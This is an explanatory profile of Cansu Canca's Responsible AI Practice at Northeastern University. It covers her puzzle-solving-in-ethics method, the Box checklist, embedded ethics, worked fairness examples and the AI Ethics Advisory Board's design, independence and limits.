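# Cansu Canca and the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI

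## What is the Responsible AI Practice, and what does its director do?

Cansu Canca is a philosopher who directs the Responsible AI Practice at Northeastern University in Boston. The practice is a small group of ethicists and AI scientists who advise companies and public bodies on the ethics of the AI systems they build or use, and research the same questions. "Responsible AI" is the usual name for making such systems ethically sound, lawful and accountable. Canca finds the name slightly off, since the AI itself is not responsible for anything, but conceded on the Building AI Boston podcast in March 2026 that the field has no better shorthand (*The Ethical AI Puzzle with guest Cansu Canca*, 2026).

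### The Institute

The practice belongs to Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI. The university announced the Institute in October 2019, with $50 million and a plan to hire up to 30 faculty members, according to Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern University launches Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute formally launched on April 6, 2022. That day's program, published in the Institute's *Discover Experiential AI* (2022), included a panel on whether people can trust AI at all and another on building fairness, privacy and accountability into working systems. By then the Institute had more than 90 faculty members from across the university.

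"Experiential AI" is the Institute's own term for AI with a human in the loop, where a person stays involved while the system works and supplies context and judgment that the software lacks. The Institute for Experiential AI calls this human intervention "a must - not a stop-gap measure". Its staff also work with companies on real problems, often with imperfect data, and use what they learn to guide the Institute's research and teaching. That explains why a research institute has an advisory group.

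Usama Fayyad, a computer scientist and Yahoo's first chief data officer, led the Institute at its start, from 2021 to 2025, according to Northeastern University's *Usama Fayyad*. He is now the university's senior vice provost for AI and data strategy. Samuel Scarpino is the executive director, according to the leadership list of July 2026. He returned to Northeastern from the Rockefeller Foundation in 2022 to run the Institute's life-sciences work, according to News@Northeastern's *Samuel Scarpino's passion for artificial intelligence* (2022). He still holds that job too.

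### From bioethics to AI

Canca came to AI through medical ethics. She has a doctorate in philosophy, specializing in applied ethics, and Northeastern University says she has worked for more than a decade in population-level bioethics, the ethics of health decisions that affect whole populations, such as how to share out scarce resources or when research on human subjects is acceptable. She was on the full-time faculty of the University of Hong Kong's medical school and held research posts at several Harvard schools, the National University of Singapore, Osaka University and the World Health Organization.

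Canca turned to AI ethics around 2016, when her medical school was working with health technologies that used AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Transcripción del podcast*, she recalls that the bioethicists there studied the patient's side and the physician's side but never the technology itself. She thought they were missing something, because the software had value judgments built into it. For example, a program that predicts which patients are at high risk helps determine who gets care. Canca assumed that other ethicists were already working on this, but she found no group doing so together with industry. She founded AI Ethics Lab, a consulting and research organization that became active in 2017. She said on the podcast that at the time she had to explain to companies what "AI ethics" meant before she could offer it to them.

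Canca also learned from public health that in an epidemic nobody can wait for the best possible model, so people act on the best information they have and correct themselves later. She wanted ethics advice to be just as fast, reaching developers while they were still building a system. Northeastern was then setting up the Institute and, by her account, asked for "a similar function" to the Lab's. She brought the method she had developed at the Lab, called puzzle-solving in ethics (PiE).

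Her title has changed since. She was "ethics lead" in August 2022, in Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* (2022), and still "ethics lead" in an interview in the World Economic Forum's June 2023 podcast episode *Ethics in AI* (2023). By October 18, 2023, a conference program from the Institute for Experiential AI (2023) listed her as "Director, Responsible AI Practice". Her role may have changed less than the new title suggests, because an earlier biography, CERN's *Canca, Cansu*, already described her as the ethics lead "co-leading" the practice.

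Canca still directs AI Ethics Lab. The Lab's *Founder + Director* lists both directorships, along with a research professorship in philosophy at Northeastern, and in March 2026 she described the Lab as still going. The Lab and the Practice overlap a good deal. They share a founder and a method, and at the end of the podcast Canca invited listeners to contact both. Both organizations' biographies of her also list the same consulting work for the United Nations and Interpol, so anyone crediting a piece of work to Northeastern has to check which job she did it in.

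### The team

In February 2025 the practice had seven members, according to *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?*, the Institute for Experiential AI's flyer for prospective clients. Canca, Daniel Tigard and Laura Haaber Ihle were the ethicists. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, then the Institute's director of research, was on the technical side with two other research scientists, Agata Lapedriza and Annika Schoene. Rashida Richardson was the senior AI policy expert. The even split between ethicists and scientists fits Canca's view that answering these questions in practice requires experts in both fields.

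It is harder to say who works there now. In July 2026, the leadership section of the institute's *Our People* listed Canca in the same post but no longer included Baeza-Yates. Its staff section listed none of the seven in May 2026, but that section covers mainly operations and data staff, so their absence does not show that they have left. The institute's *Responsible AI* describes the team by profession, including philosophers, computer scientists, legal scholars and psychologists, without naming anyone.

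In a typical case, a company brings a model it plans to use and asks whether the model is fair. Canca, the director, replies that the question can't be answered until someone defines "fair" for this product. The practice then tries to turn the chosen definition into something engineers can build. It also reviews how organizations govern their AI, trains their staff and gives them access to a board of outside experts. Canca's public work includes more than 100 talks on AI ethics, by the Lab's count, and she is a founding editor of the journal *AI & Ethics*.

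### Why a philosopher?

Canca has argued for this kind of job for years in much the same terms. Her fullest early statements are in two interviews from 2024, the year Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave her a Rise25 award. One interviewer worked for her employer and the other for Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation outlet that partnered on the award. The hosts of the March 2026 podcast admired her. None of these interviewers challenged her much, and some of the best material for a skeptic comes from Canca's own remarks.

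Canca's central claim is that "What is the right thing to do?" is a philosophical question. In Northeastern Global News' *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI?*, she said that lawyers and AI scientists were already working on AI, but that this question belongs to ethics, which is part of philosophy. On the podcast, she said the same of every question with a "should" in it, and compared the philosophy behind such questions to the math behind a technical one.

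Fairness is her standard example, and a made-up case shows why. Suppose a bank lends to everyone above a certain credit score, and 60 of 100 applicants from one group qualify, compared with 40 of 100 from another. The bank could equalize the approval rates by lowering the cutoff for the second group, but then it would no longer apply the same standard to everyone. An engineer can build either system, but the data can't determine which one to build.

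The law sometimes settles an ethical question. US lending law, for example, generally forbids different standards by race, and a lawyer can tell a bank this without a philosopher's help. But Canca said in the 2023 interview that regulation cannot manage every detail. Doctors have medical law and still need medical ethics for the daily decisions that the law leaves open. That seems right, and it means there is still plenty of work for philosophers.

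A harder problem is that philosophers do not agree about fairness either. Canca says that the definitions conflict and that she does not come to clients with the answers. On the podcast she told practitioners that they "will be sometimes wrong" and should publish, monitor and try again. In 2023, the World Economic Forum's interviewer asked her how anyone could make generative AI ethical. She said that she had no answer and that nobody in her sessions at a summit on the subject had found a great one. She also said that philosophers tend to be abstract and have themselves to blame if practitioners find them irrelevant.

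A philosopher brings a clearer question and a more consistent way of working through it, and both are worth having. Whether they lead to better decisions than careful engineers and lawyers would reach by themselves is an empirical question, and Canca's interviews offer examples but no comparison. Canca likes to say that if you are not deciding, somebody else is, because no AI system is free of value judgments. This is a good argument for deciding deliberately, but neither it nor expertise establishes whether the right to decide belongs to the company, its ethicist, the legislature or the people who apply for the loans.

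### Systematically bad, systematically good

Canca said in 2024 that AI's biggest risk is that it is systematic and efficient: "if you create a bad system, it is systematically and efficiently bad." A biased loan officer harms only the applicants who happen to get that officer, while a biased model quickly and consistently harms everyone in the group it is biased against. A system that improves on current practice will spread the improvement just as thoroughly.

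Canca has ordinary systems in mind. In Context's *Q&A*, she gave the example of software that ranks jobs, courses and credit cards, and may hide the good ones from people because of their gender or background without their knowing. In 2023, she described a risk score that wrongly gives a sick person low priority for care. "It's not a Terminator situation, but the fairness question kills people," she said. In March 2026, she made the same point using the example of an insurer that should pay when someone falls ill.

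This is convincing for scoring and ranking software, but less convincing as an account of AI's *biggest* risk. Generative systems also make errors that aren't systematic. In the same 2023 podcast episode, the host described how a chatbot had invented a ten-year marriage and ten children for an unmarried, childless colleague. An auditor can find lending bias by comparing thousands of decisions, but invented facts have to be caught one at a time. Canca herself said then that generative AI was extremely hard to make safe because it is so complex and has so many uses. She also set doomsday scenarios aside as mostly unrelated to the real risks, because present harms are serious. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control will want a fuller argument, since present harms can be serious without being the largest.

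John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern and a colleague of Canca's, studies what happens when one model makes the decisions for a whole sector. In Northeastern Global News' *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern’s groundbreaking responsible AI center*, he said that some hiring managers might dislike people with purple shoes and others might like them, but if every manager is the same manager, those people are shut out. If ten employers judge a candidate independently, and each has an even chance of saying no, all ten will refuse about one time in a thousand. If all ten use the same model, and it has an even chance of saying no, they will all refuse half the time. This would happen even if the model were better than any of the ten managers, so being systematic has a drawback even when the system is good.

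### Can investors move faster than the law?

People usually look to policy to give companies incentives to adopt responsible AI, Canca said in 2024, but "the market is faster, and more agile." If investors favored companies with better AI practices, companies would have a reason to improve besides obeying the rules. She had just worked on a responsible AI playbook for investors, published through the World Economic Forum.

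On the 2026 podcast she made a related argument, that ethical AI is often just AI that works. She gave the example of a bank that wants to find every customer who would repay a loan. Its historical data contain old biases, and some groups hardly appear in them because they never had access to banks. A model that learns from those data will turn away good customers, and fixing the bias lets the bank find them. She made a similar point about hiring software that overlooks a strong candidate because she is a woman.

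The bank example works because the rejected customers were profitable. When fairness means serving people who cost more, that business case no longer holds. Canca thinks such direct conflicts between ethics and profit are rare. But she also mentioned systems optimized for engagement and products whose sellers need you to see them 500 times a day, and it is not obvious that the ethical choice is also the profitable one in those cases.

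Her other remarks weaken the investor argument. Also in 2024, she told Context that most companies treated AI ethics as almost a branch of communications and PR, and that their incentive still seemed to come from regulation and market perception. If so, investors may be rewarding the appearance of responsibility, and they may be responding partly to regulation, when they were supposed to act faster than it. In November 2025 Northeastern Global News reported her view that responsible AI is typically the first thing companies cut from an AI project. Four months later she said on the podcast that ethics does not necessarily come first for businesses, however much people talk about returns. These remarks don't prove that investor pressure cannot work, since it may have had too little time, but they imply that the market has so far cut responsible AI programs at least as readily as it has started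 them.

By 2026 Canca was putting more weight on universities, arguing that they have in-house experts and the public's trust, and can be impartial because they have no product to push. But in her abstract for a keynote that May, published in AI Ethics Lab's *AIxEd Leadership Summit* (2026), she called higher education "remarkably slow" to adopt meaningful responsible AI practices. Her own group also seeks business from companies. The February 2025 flyer ends its pitch to them with "Schedule a strategy session!"

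## How was the PiE model carried into a university?

Northeastern University says that puzzle-solving in ethics (PiE), the method Canca brought from AI Ethics Lab, "now forms the basis" of the Institute's responsible AI framework. The Lab still offers the method to companies and investors on its current home page, *PiE Model*.

### How does a PiE analysis work?

AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* dates the method to 2018. The Lab named it after puzzles because people often have to work out the right decision when they face an ethical question. It prefers "puzzle" to "problem" because it wants teams to look for the good a product could do as well as the harm.

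Canca gave the example of an AI health coach in *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D* (Forbes, 2019). The coach collects a person's health data around the clock from wearables, social media and home assistants, then advises the person on how to live.

The team starts by finding the ethical puzzles. Insurers and employers would want the coach's data, and they may not act in the user's interests. A tool that is good at changing habits might do so by manipulating its users. If the training data include too few people of one race or gender, the coach will make more mistakes about them. Canca wants developers to learn to spot such puzzles themselves, as "first responders", because they know the product best.

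Next, the team lays out the risks and opportunities with a tool called the Box. Ethicists then work through the options with the developers and people who know the field, in this case health. Canca's article leaves open how hard the coach may push someone who wants to exercise but can't get started. One possible answer is to let users choose their own goals and switch off any prompt.

Finally, the engineers build the switch. Canca told Northeastern Global News in 2024 that making a value judgment is not enough, and that "you turn it into a design action".

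Some questions are too big for a product team, such as whether the company should sell the coach to an oppressive government. Canca wants company policy to settle them, so that each team doesn't have to improvise.

### What is in the Box?

The Box is a checklist with sliders. It groups about twenty narrower principles under three broad ones: respecting autonomy (such as consent and privacy), avoiding harm and doing good (such as accuracy and safety), and ensuring justice (such as equality and accountability). The team rates the product on each narrower principle. The online version, part of AI Ethics Lab's *Dynamics of AI Principles* (2020), uses a scale from "none" to "high".

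AI Ethics Lab's manual, *What is the Box?*, works through the example of a hiring algorithm. A large technology firm wants software to shortlist applicants, and its human resources staff will read only the CVs that score above a threshold. The developers train the software on the firm's past hiring data. They know that men have always dominated the firm's leadership, so they hide each applicant's gender. The Lab rates the software low on transparency, explainability and human control, because neither the applicants nor the staff can see how it works. It rates the software average on well-being and impact. The software also scores low on justice, because hiding gender is unlikely to remove the bias in the old data and rejected applicants have no way to appeal.

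The theory comes from Canca's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* (2020). By then, organizations had published more than 100 sets of AI principles, most of them too vague to guide anyone. Canca attributed this to the lists mixing two kinds of principles. For example, she calls respect for autonomy a "core" principle because autonomy is valuable for its own sake, and transparency an "instrumental" one because it is valuable only for protecting something else, such as autonomy or justice.

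Canca lets developers swap one instrumental principle for another, as long as the core principles stay protected. For example, software that helps judges set bail has to be explainable because defendants need to be able to challenge it, but software that saves energy in a car doesn't. Requiring an explanation there could make the software less accurate or less safe.

Canca does not let developers trade off core principles in the same way. Suppose researchers need personal data quickly to build a test for a dangerous, contagious disease. Asking everyone for consent would lead to more infections, but not asking would violate people's autonomy. In such cases, Canca tells developers to call in an ethicist. If several options still look equally permissible after a full analysis, the organization chooses among them based on its stated priorities.

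I think the Box is most useful for showing developers when to stop and get help. Its ratings depend on the judgment of the people moving the sliders, so a team that has overlooked a privacy risk will give itself a high mark for privacy. The Lab itself calls the Box "only the start of an ethics analysis".

### What is wrong with a review board?

PiE is meant as an alternative to what Canca calls "ethics policing", in which a board reviews a project against a list of principles and approves or blocks it. Biomedical research adopted this system after researchers abused human subjects during the Second World War and into the 1970s. In 2019 Canca saw people in AI copying it. A group called AI4People had just condensed 47 proposed principles into five, four of which were the standard principles of bioethics.

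Canca objects that such a list doesn't establish which principle takes priority when two conflict. She also objects to the boards because they are removed from the researchers, typically allow no appeal, and concentrate on blocking things. She would rather have ethicists on the project team, as employees or consultants, solving problems as they come up.

Other critics of review boards want to improve them. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute finds that many boards lack the resources, expertise and training to judge AI research, and makes eight recommendations.

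### What did Northeastern keep, and what did it add?

In its one-line statement about PiE, Northeastern doesn't say which parts it kept. To give a better idea, the table compares the four services in AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* with the five in the Institute for Experiential AI's February 2025 flyer. Neither organization publishes this matching, so the pairs are a matter of judgment.

| AI Ethics Lab | The practice, February 2025 | Main difference |
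|---|---|---|
| Roadmap: assesses an organization's ethical readiness and plans next steps | Maturity assessment and action plan | Adds advice on what to build or buy |
| Strategy: "Playbook, Process, People" | Governance: "People, Process, Playbook" | Adds scorecards |
| Analysis of a product or project, with the Box as the required part | Product and project analysis | Adds legal compliance; no mention of the Box |
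| Training for developers, managers and users | Training for organizations, managers and employees | Very little |
| Advisory sessions, as an optional part of analysis | Advisory, as a separate service | Adds the AI Ethics Advisory Board |

The first four rows match closely, including the three P's. Northeastern University's sales presentation, *Partnership overview*, is even closer to the Lab's wording, with "Responsible AI Roadmaps", "AI Ethics Analysis" and "Responsible AI Strategies". These similarities and the shared director make the university's claim about PiE easy to believe. They are weaker evidence of what the staff do once a project starts, and they don't show whether the staff still use the Box.

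The university mainly added technical audits and the board of outside experts. The flyer lists audits of models for "impact, transparency, and bias", which the Lab's service list does not include, and the practice had AI scientists on staff to do them. Canca had criticized boards that rule on a project from a distance, but the Lab's strategy service included helping clients set up their own ethics boards, so she did not oppose all boards.

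Northeastern also has an AI Solutions Hub, which builds AI for paying clients. According to the presentation, the practice's experts are "integrated across projects" there. This lets the ethicists work alongside the engineers from the start, which the Lab could not easily offer.

### "Is this model fair?"

Even a perfectly accurate model leaves this question open. Suppose a client wants a model to choose trainees for its job-training program, and groups A and B have 100 applicants each. Sixty applicants in group A and 40 in group B would finish the course. A perfectly accurate model selects those 100 people.

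It is fair in the sense that everyone who would finish gets a place, but not in the sense that both groups get places at the same rate, because 60% of A gets in and only 40% of B does.

If the client makes the rates equal by selecting 50 from each group, the model has to reject 10 of A's 60 finishers and accept 10 of B's 60 applicants who will drop out. A finisher in A then has a 50-in-60 chance of a place, about 83%, while a finisher in B is certain of one, so the change makes the model fair by one definition and unfair by the other.

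A different equal rate doesn't help. If the model takes 40 from each group, it turns away 20 finishers from A. If it takes 60 from each, it accepts 20 people from B who will drop out. Any equal rate between 40 and 60 causes 20 mistakes in total, and the rate only determines how they are split between the groups.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict, since the model was already perfect. Someone has to choose a definition before an engineer can optimize for it, and Canca said in 2024 that the definition shifts from project to project. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021), from another part of Northeastern University, similarly argues that concepts such as justice need specific content before they can guide action.

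The right answer can differ even when the numbers are the same. Suppose the model picks patients for urgent follow-up, and 60 people in A and 40 in B are sick. Equal rates would deny care to 10 sick people to see 10 healthy ones, and hardly anyone would call that fair. Equal rates are easier to defend in the training program, especially if the client is partly to blame for the gap. If classes meet in the evening and more of B's applicants work nights, for example, the client should probably add a daytime class and leave the model alone. Someone who knows the program is more likely to notice this than a philosopher or an engineer, which is a good argument for PiE's mixed teams.

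The case also exposes a gap in the theory behind the Box. Canca's 2020 rule sends developers to an ethicist when core principles conflict, but here the two definitions of fairness both belong to justice. Canca notes that "justice" covers several theories, including equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off. But a developer who followed her rule could still treat these theories as interchangeable and pick the easiest to code. The rule should also cover conflicts within a core principle.

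### Ethicists inside the team

The practice also uses embedded ethics, in which an ethicist works inside the development team for the whole project. The approach came to Northeastern largely through Daniel Tigard, one of the practice's ethicists, who had worked on it at the Technical University of Munich. Tigard co-wrote *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022), a proposal that calls having a dedicated ethicist on the team the "gold standard" and recommends that, where a project can't afford one, an ethicist from elsewhere at least join its meetings regularly.

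*A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* cites earlier versions of the idea in the ethics program of the Human Genome Project and at a neurotechnology center that had its own ethics team for ten years.

Embedded ethics and PiE have a lot in common. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you", and the Lab describes its experts in nearly the same words. The essay drew on *Who Are Embedded Ethicists?*, a Northeastern University workshop that Canca had hosted the month before.

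But PiE is mainly about how to reason through an ethical question and what an organization needs to do so, while embedded ethics is about where the ethicist works and for how long. Embedded ethics also has a narrower focus. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* observes that its "practice" is the engineering process. PiE covers company policy as well.

They also disagree about who should decide when an ethicist is needed. In Canca's 2020 article, developers use the Box and call an ethicist when they hit a hard conflict. McLennan and colleagues say this isn't enough, because developers will miss some problems. I find this convincing, because whether a problem is noticed depends on who is looking, just as the Box's ratings depend on who moves the sliders.

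The practice also sells services other than embedded ethics. Tigard says embedded work often takes months, and contrasts it with compliance auditing and with consultants who make recommendations and move on. The February 2025 flyer offers audits and one-on-one consultations. Offering both is reasonable, but a client who buys an audit of a finished model gets a review rather than embedded ethics.

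### Can an embedded ethicist stay independent?

Canca's account of how review boards began makes this question harder for her. She wants developers to be trusted collaborators, but biomedical research got its boards because some researchers had not deserved trust. A collaborator can advise a team to stop but, unlike a board, cannot force it to.

Some people who do embedded ethics admit the difficulty. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, a review from inside a European cancer project, says the embedded ethicist "may not be fully independent". It also warns that ethicists who focus on one project can lose sight of larger injustices, and suggests that an external ethicist check the work.

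McLennan and colleagues worry about "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethicists to look good without changing anything. They expect ethicists to work under people with far more power, and cite the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They recommend that the team agree at the outset on who decides and how to handle disagreements. They also want it to report the issues it found, its reasoning and whatever it left unresolved, as far as confidentiality allows. They accept that outside enforcement, through regulation or certification, will sometimes be necessary.

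These are good replies, but both the external check and the enforcement bring back someone outside the team with the standing to object, which is a large concession. Tigard's position has varied. In the abstract for *Embedded Ethics in Theory and Practice*, a February 2025 Northeastern University talk, he suggested seeing embedded ethics as "a preparatory mode of regulation". Five months later he wrote that it "isn't about oversight or regulation". Both can be true if embedded ethicists prepare a team for rules that somebody else enforces, and that seems to me the most defensible view.

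Money makes it even harder for ethicists to stay independent. McLennan and colleagues call it crucial to keep ethics separate from efforts to make a product more marketable. Tigard co-wrote that paper, but his 2025 essay promotes embedded ethics as "a competitive business advantage" that makes products more likely to be adopted. An ethicist hired on those terms will find it awkward to say that nobody should build the product. At Northeastern, clients pay for the practice's work, and when the AI Solutions Hub builds the product, the practice's ethicists are advising on their colleagues' project.

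### Does it work?

The best evidence comes from *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024), another paper that Tigard co-wrote. It describes nine methods, including interviews, workshops and bias analyses, that the Munich group and its partners used in seven health AI projects. None of these projects belonged to the Northeastern practice.

One team tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that the gap in performance between men and women was larger among old patients than young ones, which left old women worst off. Another team was building software to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals and made sure it accounted for a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. In a robotics project, nursing students suggested setups for care robots that the researchers had not thought of.

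The X-ray result is a strong argument for checking models for bias, but a weaker one for embedding the person who checks, since an outside auditor could have run the same test. The other two examples support embedded ethics more, because adding a variable or rethinking a robot is easy early in a project and hard once the product is finished.

Still, these are the authors' accounts of their own work. A proper test would give some teams an embedded ethicist and similar teams an outside review, then compare biased errors, complaints and late redesigns. Willem and colleagues make no such comparison. Neither the Lab's description of PiE nor Tigard's essay reports outcome data, although Tigard says the road should be "noticeably smoother" for organizations that take this approach. McLennan and colleagues were more careful in 2022, when they thought industry might adopt embedded ethics once its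 value had been established.

Canca's main reply is that fixing a problem early is right and also saves money. This is plausible and perhaps enough to justify trying PiE on a project, but a client can't tell from it whether PiE works better than a good review board.

### Why are universities so slow?

In the abstract for her May 2026 keynote, "Where is Responsible AI in Higher Ed?", published by AI Ethics Lab, Canca complains that universities are slow to govern AI despite their in-house experts. She argues that universities have the same task as other large organizations because they use AI in teaching, research and administration. They also develop AI and train the people who will shape its future use.

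The abstract gives no figures. *How Australasian Universities are Governing AI and Data* (Selvaratnam and Leichtweis, 2026), which covers 40 institutions, offers partial support. It reports that universities are moving from experiments with AI to routine use, with gaps in governance and too few resources. That fits Canca's complaint, but the paper also reports progress, and evidence from one region can't show that universities are slower than companies.

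If Canca is right, a lack of expertise was not the main problem, since a university can employ many ethicists and still buy a chatbot without consulting them. She promised that the keynote would present concrete components of a governance model for aligning a university's use of AI with its academic values.

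## How does the AI Ethics Advisory Board serve outside organizations?

An organization can take a single question to the AI Ethics Advisory Board instead of having an ethicist on its team for months. The Institute introduced the board on July 28, 2022, as a pool of experts who would advise companies, public bodies and others for a fee. It had 44 members, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*. Canca chaired it with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, then the Institute's director of research.

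A core group of members were Northeastern faculty, including the philosophers John Basl, Ronald Sandler and Sina Fazelpour. Rhea Kelly of Campus Technology reported that others came from institutions such as Harvard, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the Mayo Clinic, the health provider Kaiser Permanente and the manufacturer Honeywell. The whole board was to meet twice a year to discuss ethical questions about AI, while small teams did the work for clients.

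In Northeastern Global News' *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*, Canca said many companies still found AI ethics "mysterious". They needed answers to ethical questions and an orderly way of reaching them.

### From request to advice

An organization sends the board a request, which the chairs may decline if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. Otherwise, the board picks a small team with relevant expertise, and the client pays a consulting fee for the team's time. The team considers the question from all relevant angles and makes recommendations.

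Suppose a chain of clinics wants software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can book a second patient into the same slot. The board might send a computer scientist, a health compliance manager and a philosopher. The computer scientist can check how often the predictions are right. The compliance manager may know that the patients who miss appointments often have no car or can't leave work. When these patients do come, their slots are double-booked, so the people who already find it hardest to get there face the longest waits. The philosopher can ask whether it is ethical for the clinics to save money this way. The team might recommend offering those patients a ride.

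The clinics can then ignore the team. Baeza-Yates told TechTarget that the board's main purpose was to help organizations work out which questions to ask and then answer them. After that, he said, "they're on their own," though the board might publicize its recommendations if a technology was risky.

This is the only pressure on clients that the founders described, and they did not explain how risky a product has to be, who decides, or whether the client can object. The board can't carry out the threat if the contract keeps its advice confidential, but without confidentiality, a company with a risky product has a good reason to stay away. The board could reduce this problem by telling clients in advance exactly what it would publish, such as a danger to people's lives that the client refuses to fix.

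### Is it a review board?

Canca told Northeastern Global News that the board "is not a review board or a compliance board." But TechTarget later compared it to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts.

Canca is right about the board's powers. It can't stop a product, and no law makes a company consult it, as TechTarget acknowledged in its article. US rules require an IRB for all research on people that the federal government funds or regulates, and an IRB can stop a study. Northeastern University's 2019 report *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, which Sandler and Basl wrote with Steven Tiell of the consulting firm Accenture, describes how IRBs work.

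A hospital ethics committee is a closer match. Doctors bring it hard cases, and it usually advises them rather than deciding. Sandler and Basl list hospital committees among their models for AI. They also sketch a consultation that ends with a profile of a project's ethical issues instead of an approval, which is close to what the board offers. But in many hospitals a patient's family can also ask for a consultation, while the board takes its requests from organizations, so the patients in the clinic example could not bring it their complaint.

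Canca's refusal to run a review board fits the PiE model. She said the advisory board was for "truly solving questions, not just 'managing' the question for the client". That is a lot to promise when the client makes the final decision. Even if the team finds a solution to double-booking, for example, only the clinics can put it into practice.

### Access without power

Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, welcomed the board because usually only large organizations have one. He told TechTarget that it could "help democratize access to AI ethics expertise". But he said that an effective board must be able to change how a company designs and uses its products when the company breaches responsible AI principles.

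The board's design answers his first point well. Consulting a few experts should cost much less than employing them, and Sandler and Basl had already suggested outside consultation for organizations too small to staff a committee. A favorable column, Datamation's *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board* (2022), described the need for a "low-cost ethics board" that could withstand pressure. But neither the column nor the Institute gave a price, so it is hard to tell how small a company could afford the board's services.

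The board fails Kompella's second test by design. Many of its clients probably intend to follow the advice they pay for, but this also means that the companies most in need of stopping will never apply.

Sandler and Basl think a veto may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, and that it could be too burdensome elsewhere. Basl later argued in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Building an AI Ethics Ecosystem* (2025) that medicine combines practical tools, governance that gives people a reason to use them, education and basic research, rather than relying on any single tool or committee. He wants the same for AI. On this view, an advisory board can be useful without power, as long as something else, such as regulation, gives companies a reason to listen.

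A client could also give the team some power by contract. The clinics could agree not to switch on the software until they had fixed each serious problem or publicly explained why they hadn't. The board's published procedure neither provides for this nor rules it out.

The lack of follow-up may be a worse weakness than the lack of a veto. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, founder of the analyst firm Deep Analysis, told TechTarget that few AI systems are unethical by design, and that it is hard to know whether a system is doing the right thing until it is in operation. He was most concerned about systems that make decisions about a person's finances, health or freedom. Committees that oversee research can monitor a study after approving it. If a team advises the clinics in March and the software starts misjudging patients at a new branch in September, the team will not know unless the clinics come back and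 pay again.

### Will companies tell outsiders?

Nigel Duffy, an engineer and former top AI executive at the accounting firm EY, doubted that some companies would consult the board. Whether a system is biased against a race or gender is a sensitive question, he said, and many companies might want to discuss it in-house.

The board's structure eases Duffy's problem a little, because only a small team needs to see each case, and with 44 members the board can leave out anyone who works for a competitor. But the possibility of publicity makes the problem worse. Kompella wanted a board that could force changes. A voluntary board can't fully satisfy both Kompella and Duffy, because the more power it has to force changes, the fewer nervous companies will volunteer.

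Duffy also said that the people who use AI in a business and the people who handle compliance often lack the skills to talk to each other. The board seems well suited to help with this, because one of its members, Tamiko Eto, managed research compliance, privacy and the IRB at Kaiser Permanente and could sit on a team with an AI scientist.

His last concern was that the board was essentially academic. He thought it could play a very important role by connecting companies with "impacted communities", the people who suffer when a system is biased. Baeza-Yates said that diversity had been a key factor in choosing the members, and mentioned gender, geography and type of industry. That diversity is valuable, but it is diversity among experts, and a team can have all three kinds without including anyone who has missed an appointment because the bus didn't come.

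Sandler and Basl dealt with this in 2019 by adding "citizen participants", such as a consumer advocate or a community representative, to the technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts on their model committee. They recommend such members only for some cases, and the clinics would be one. The Institute's descriptions of the board mention only experts. A team could still interview patients before advising the clinics, and interviewing ten would probably teach it more than consulting another professor.

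### Can a board be independent if its clients pay?

The Institute for Experiential AI describes its AI Ethics Advisory Board as "independent" and the board's guidance as "conflict-free" on the board's web page. Northeastern University also promises "unbiased guidance" in its February 2025 flyer for the Responsible AI Practice.

The board is independent of a client's management. Sandler and Basl point out that committees on animal and stem-cell research often include at least one person from outside the organization, who is free of its internal pressures. Everyone on one of the board's teams should be an outsider, so the client's chief executive can't fire them or deny them a promotion.

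The advisory board is not financially independent of its clients, though this is less damaging than it sounds. A consulting fee is a modest temptation to someone with a full-time job at a university or hospital. Drug companies also pay commercial IRBs to review their trials, and few people consider those reviews worthless. But commercial IRBs have to follow federal rules about who sits on them and what they must check, while the advisory board has only the rules it sets for itself.

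The Institute's own interests are a bigger problem. It sells the board alongside the practice and the AI Solutions Hub, and a client that likes the board's advice may then buy staff training or pay the Hub to build its next model. When the board began, the power to turn a client away belonged to its two chairs, who both worked for the Institute. A chair who declined a request or publicized a danger might have lost their employer a customer.

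Accountants have faced the same conflict. Since 2002, US law has barred a firm that audits a public company from selling that company many kinds of consulting. The board's public descriptions contain no comparable rule. The chairs may decline a request over a conflict of interest, but they would have to notice any conflict themselves, including their own.

Clients may also come to the board for protection rather than honest advice. The Datamation column argued that if something goes wrong, a company that followed the board's recommendations has powerful protection against the charge that it did harm on purpose, and that penalties for deliberate wrongdoing are typically more than ten times larger. This gives companies a reason to consult the board, but it also gives some of them a reason to hope for a lenient team. If a company ignores the advice, however, the recommendations would be evidence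 that it knew about the problem.

Calling the board "independent" is therefore fair if the word means free from the client's control, but calling it "conflict-free" is an overstatement. Sandler and Basl suggest safeguards for committees inside organizations, including clear rules for appointing and removing members, a ban on retaliation and, in some cases, anonymous votes. They also want organizations to think carefully about what to disclose, since openness builds trust but members need some confidentiality to speak freely. The Institute could easily adopt most of these safeguards. The most useful addition would be a rule against advising on any product the Hub has built or hopes to build.

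### The board in 2026

The Institute was still offering the board on its website in June 2026, with "more than 40 multidisciplinary experts". The page doesn't list the chairs, the members or the fee.

No public source establishes who chairs the board now. Canca's Northeastern biography, as of September 2026, does not mention the board. Baeza-Yates left his post as the Institute's director of research in March 2025, according to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*. That May, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced that he would direct its new AI institute, and in September he became a part-time professor at KTH in Stockholm. He is still a visiting professor at Northeastern, and the board has always had outside members, so he could have stayed on. But his personal website describes his work on several responsible AI committees and advisory boards without mentioning this one.

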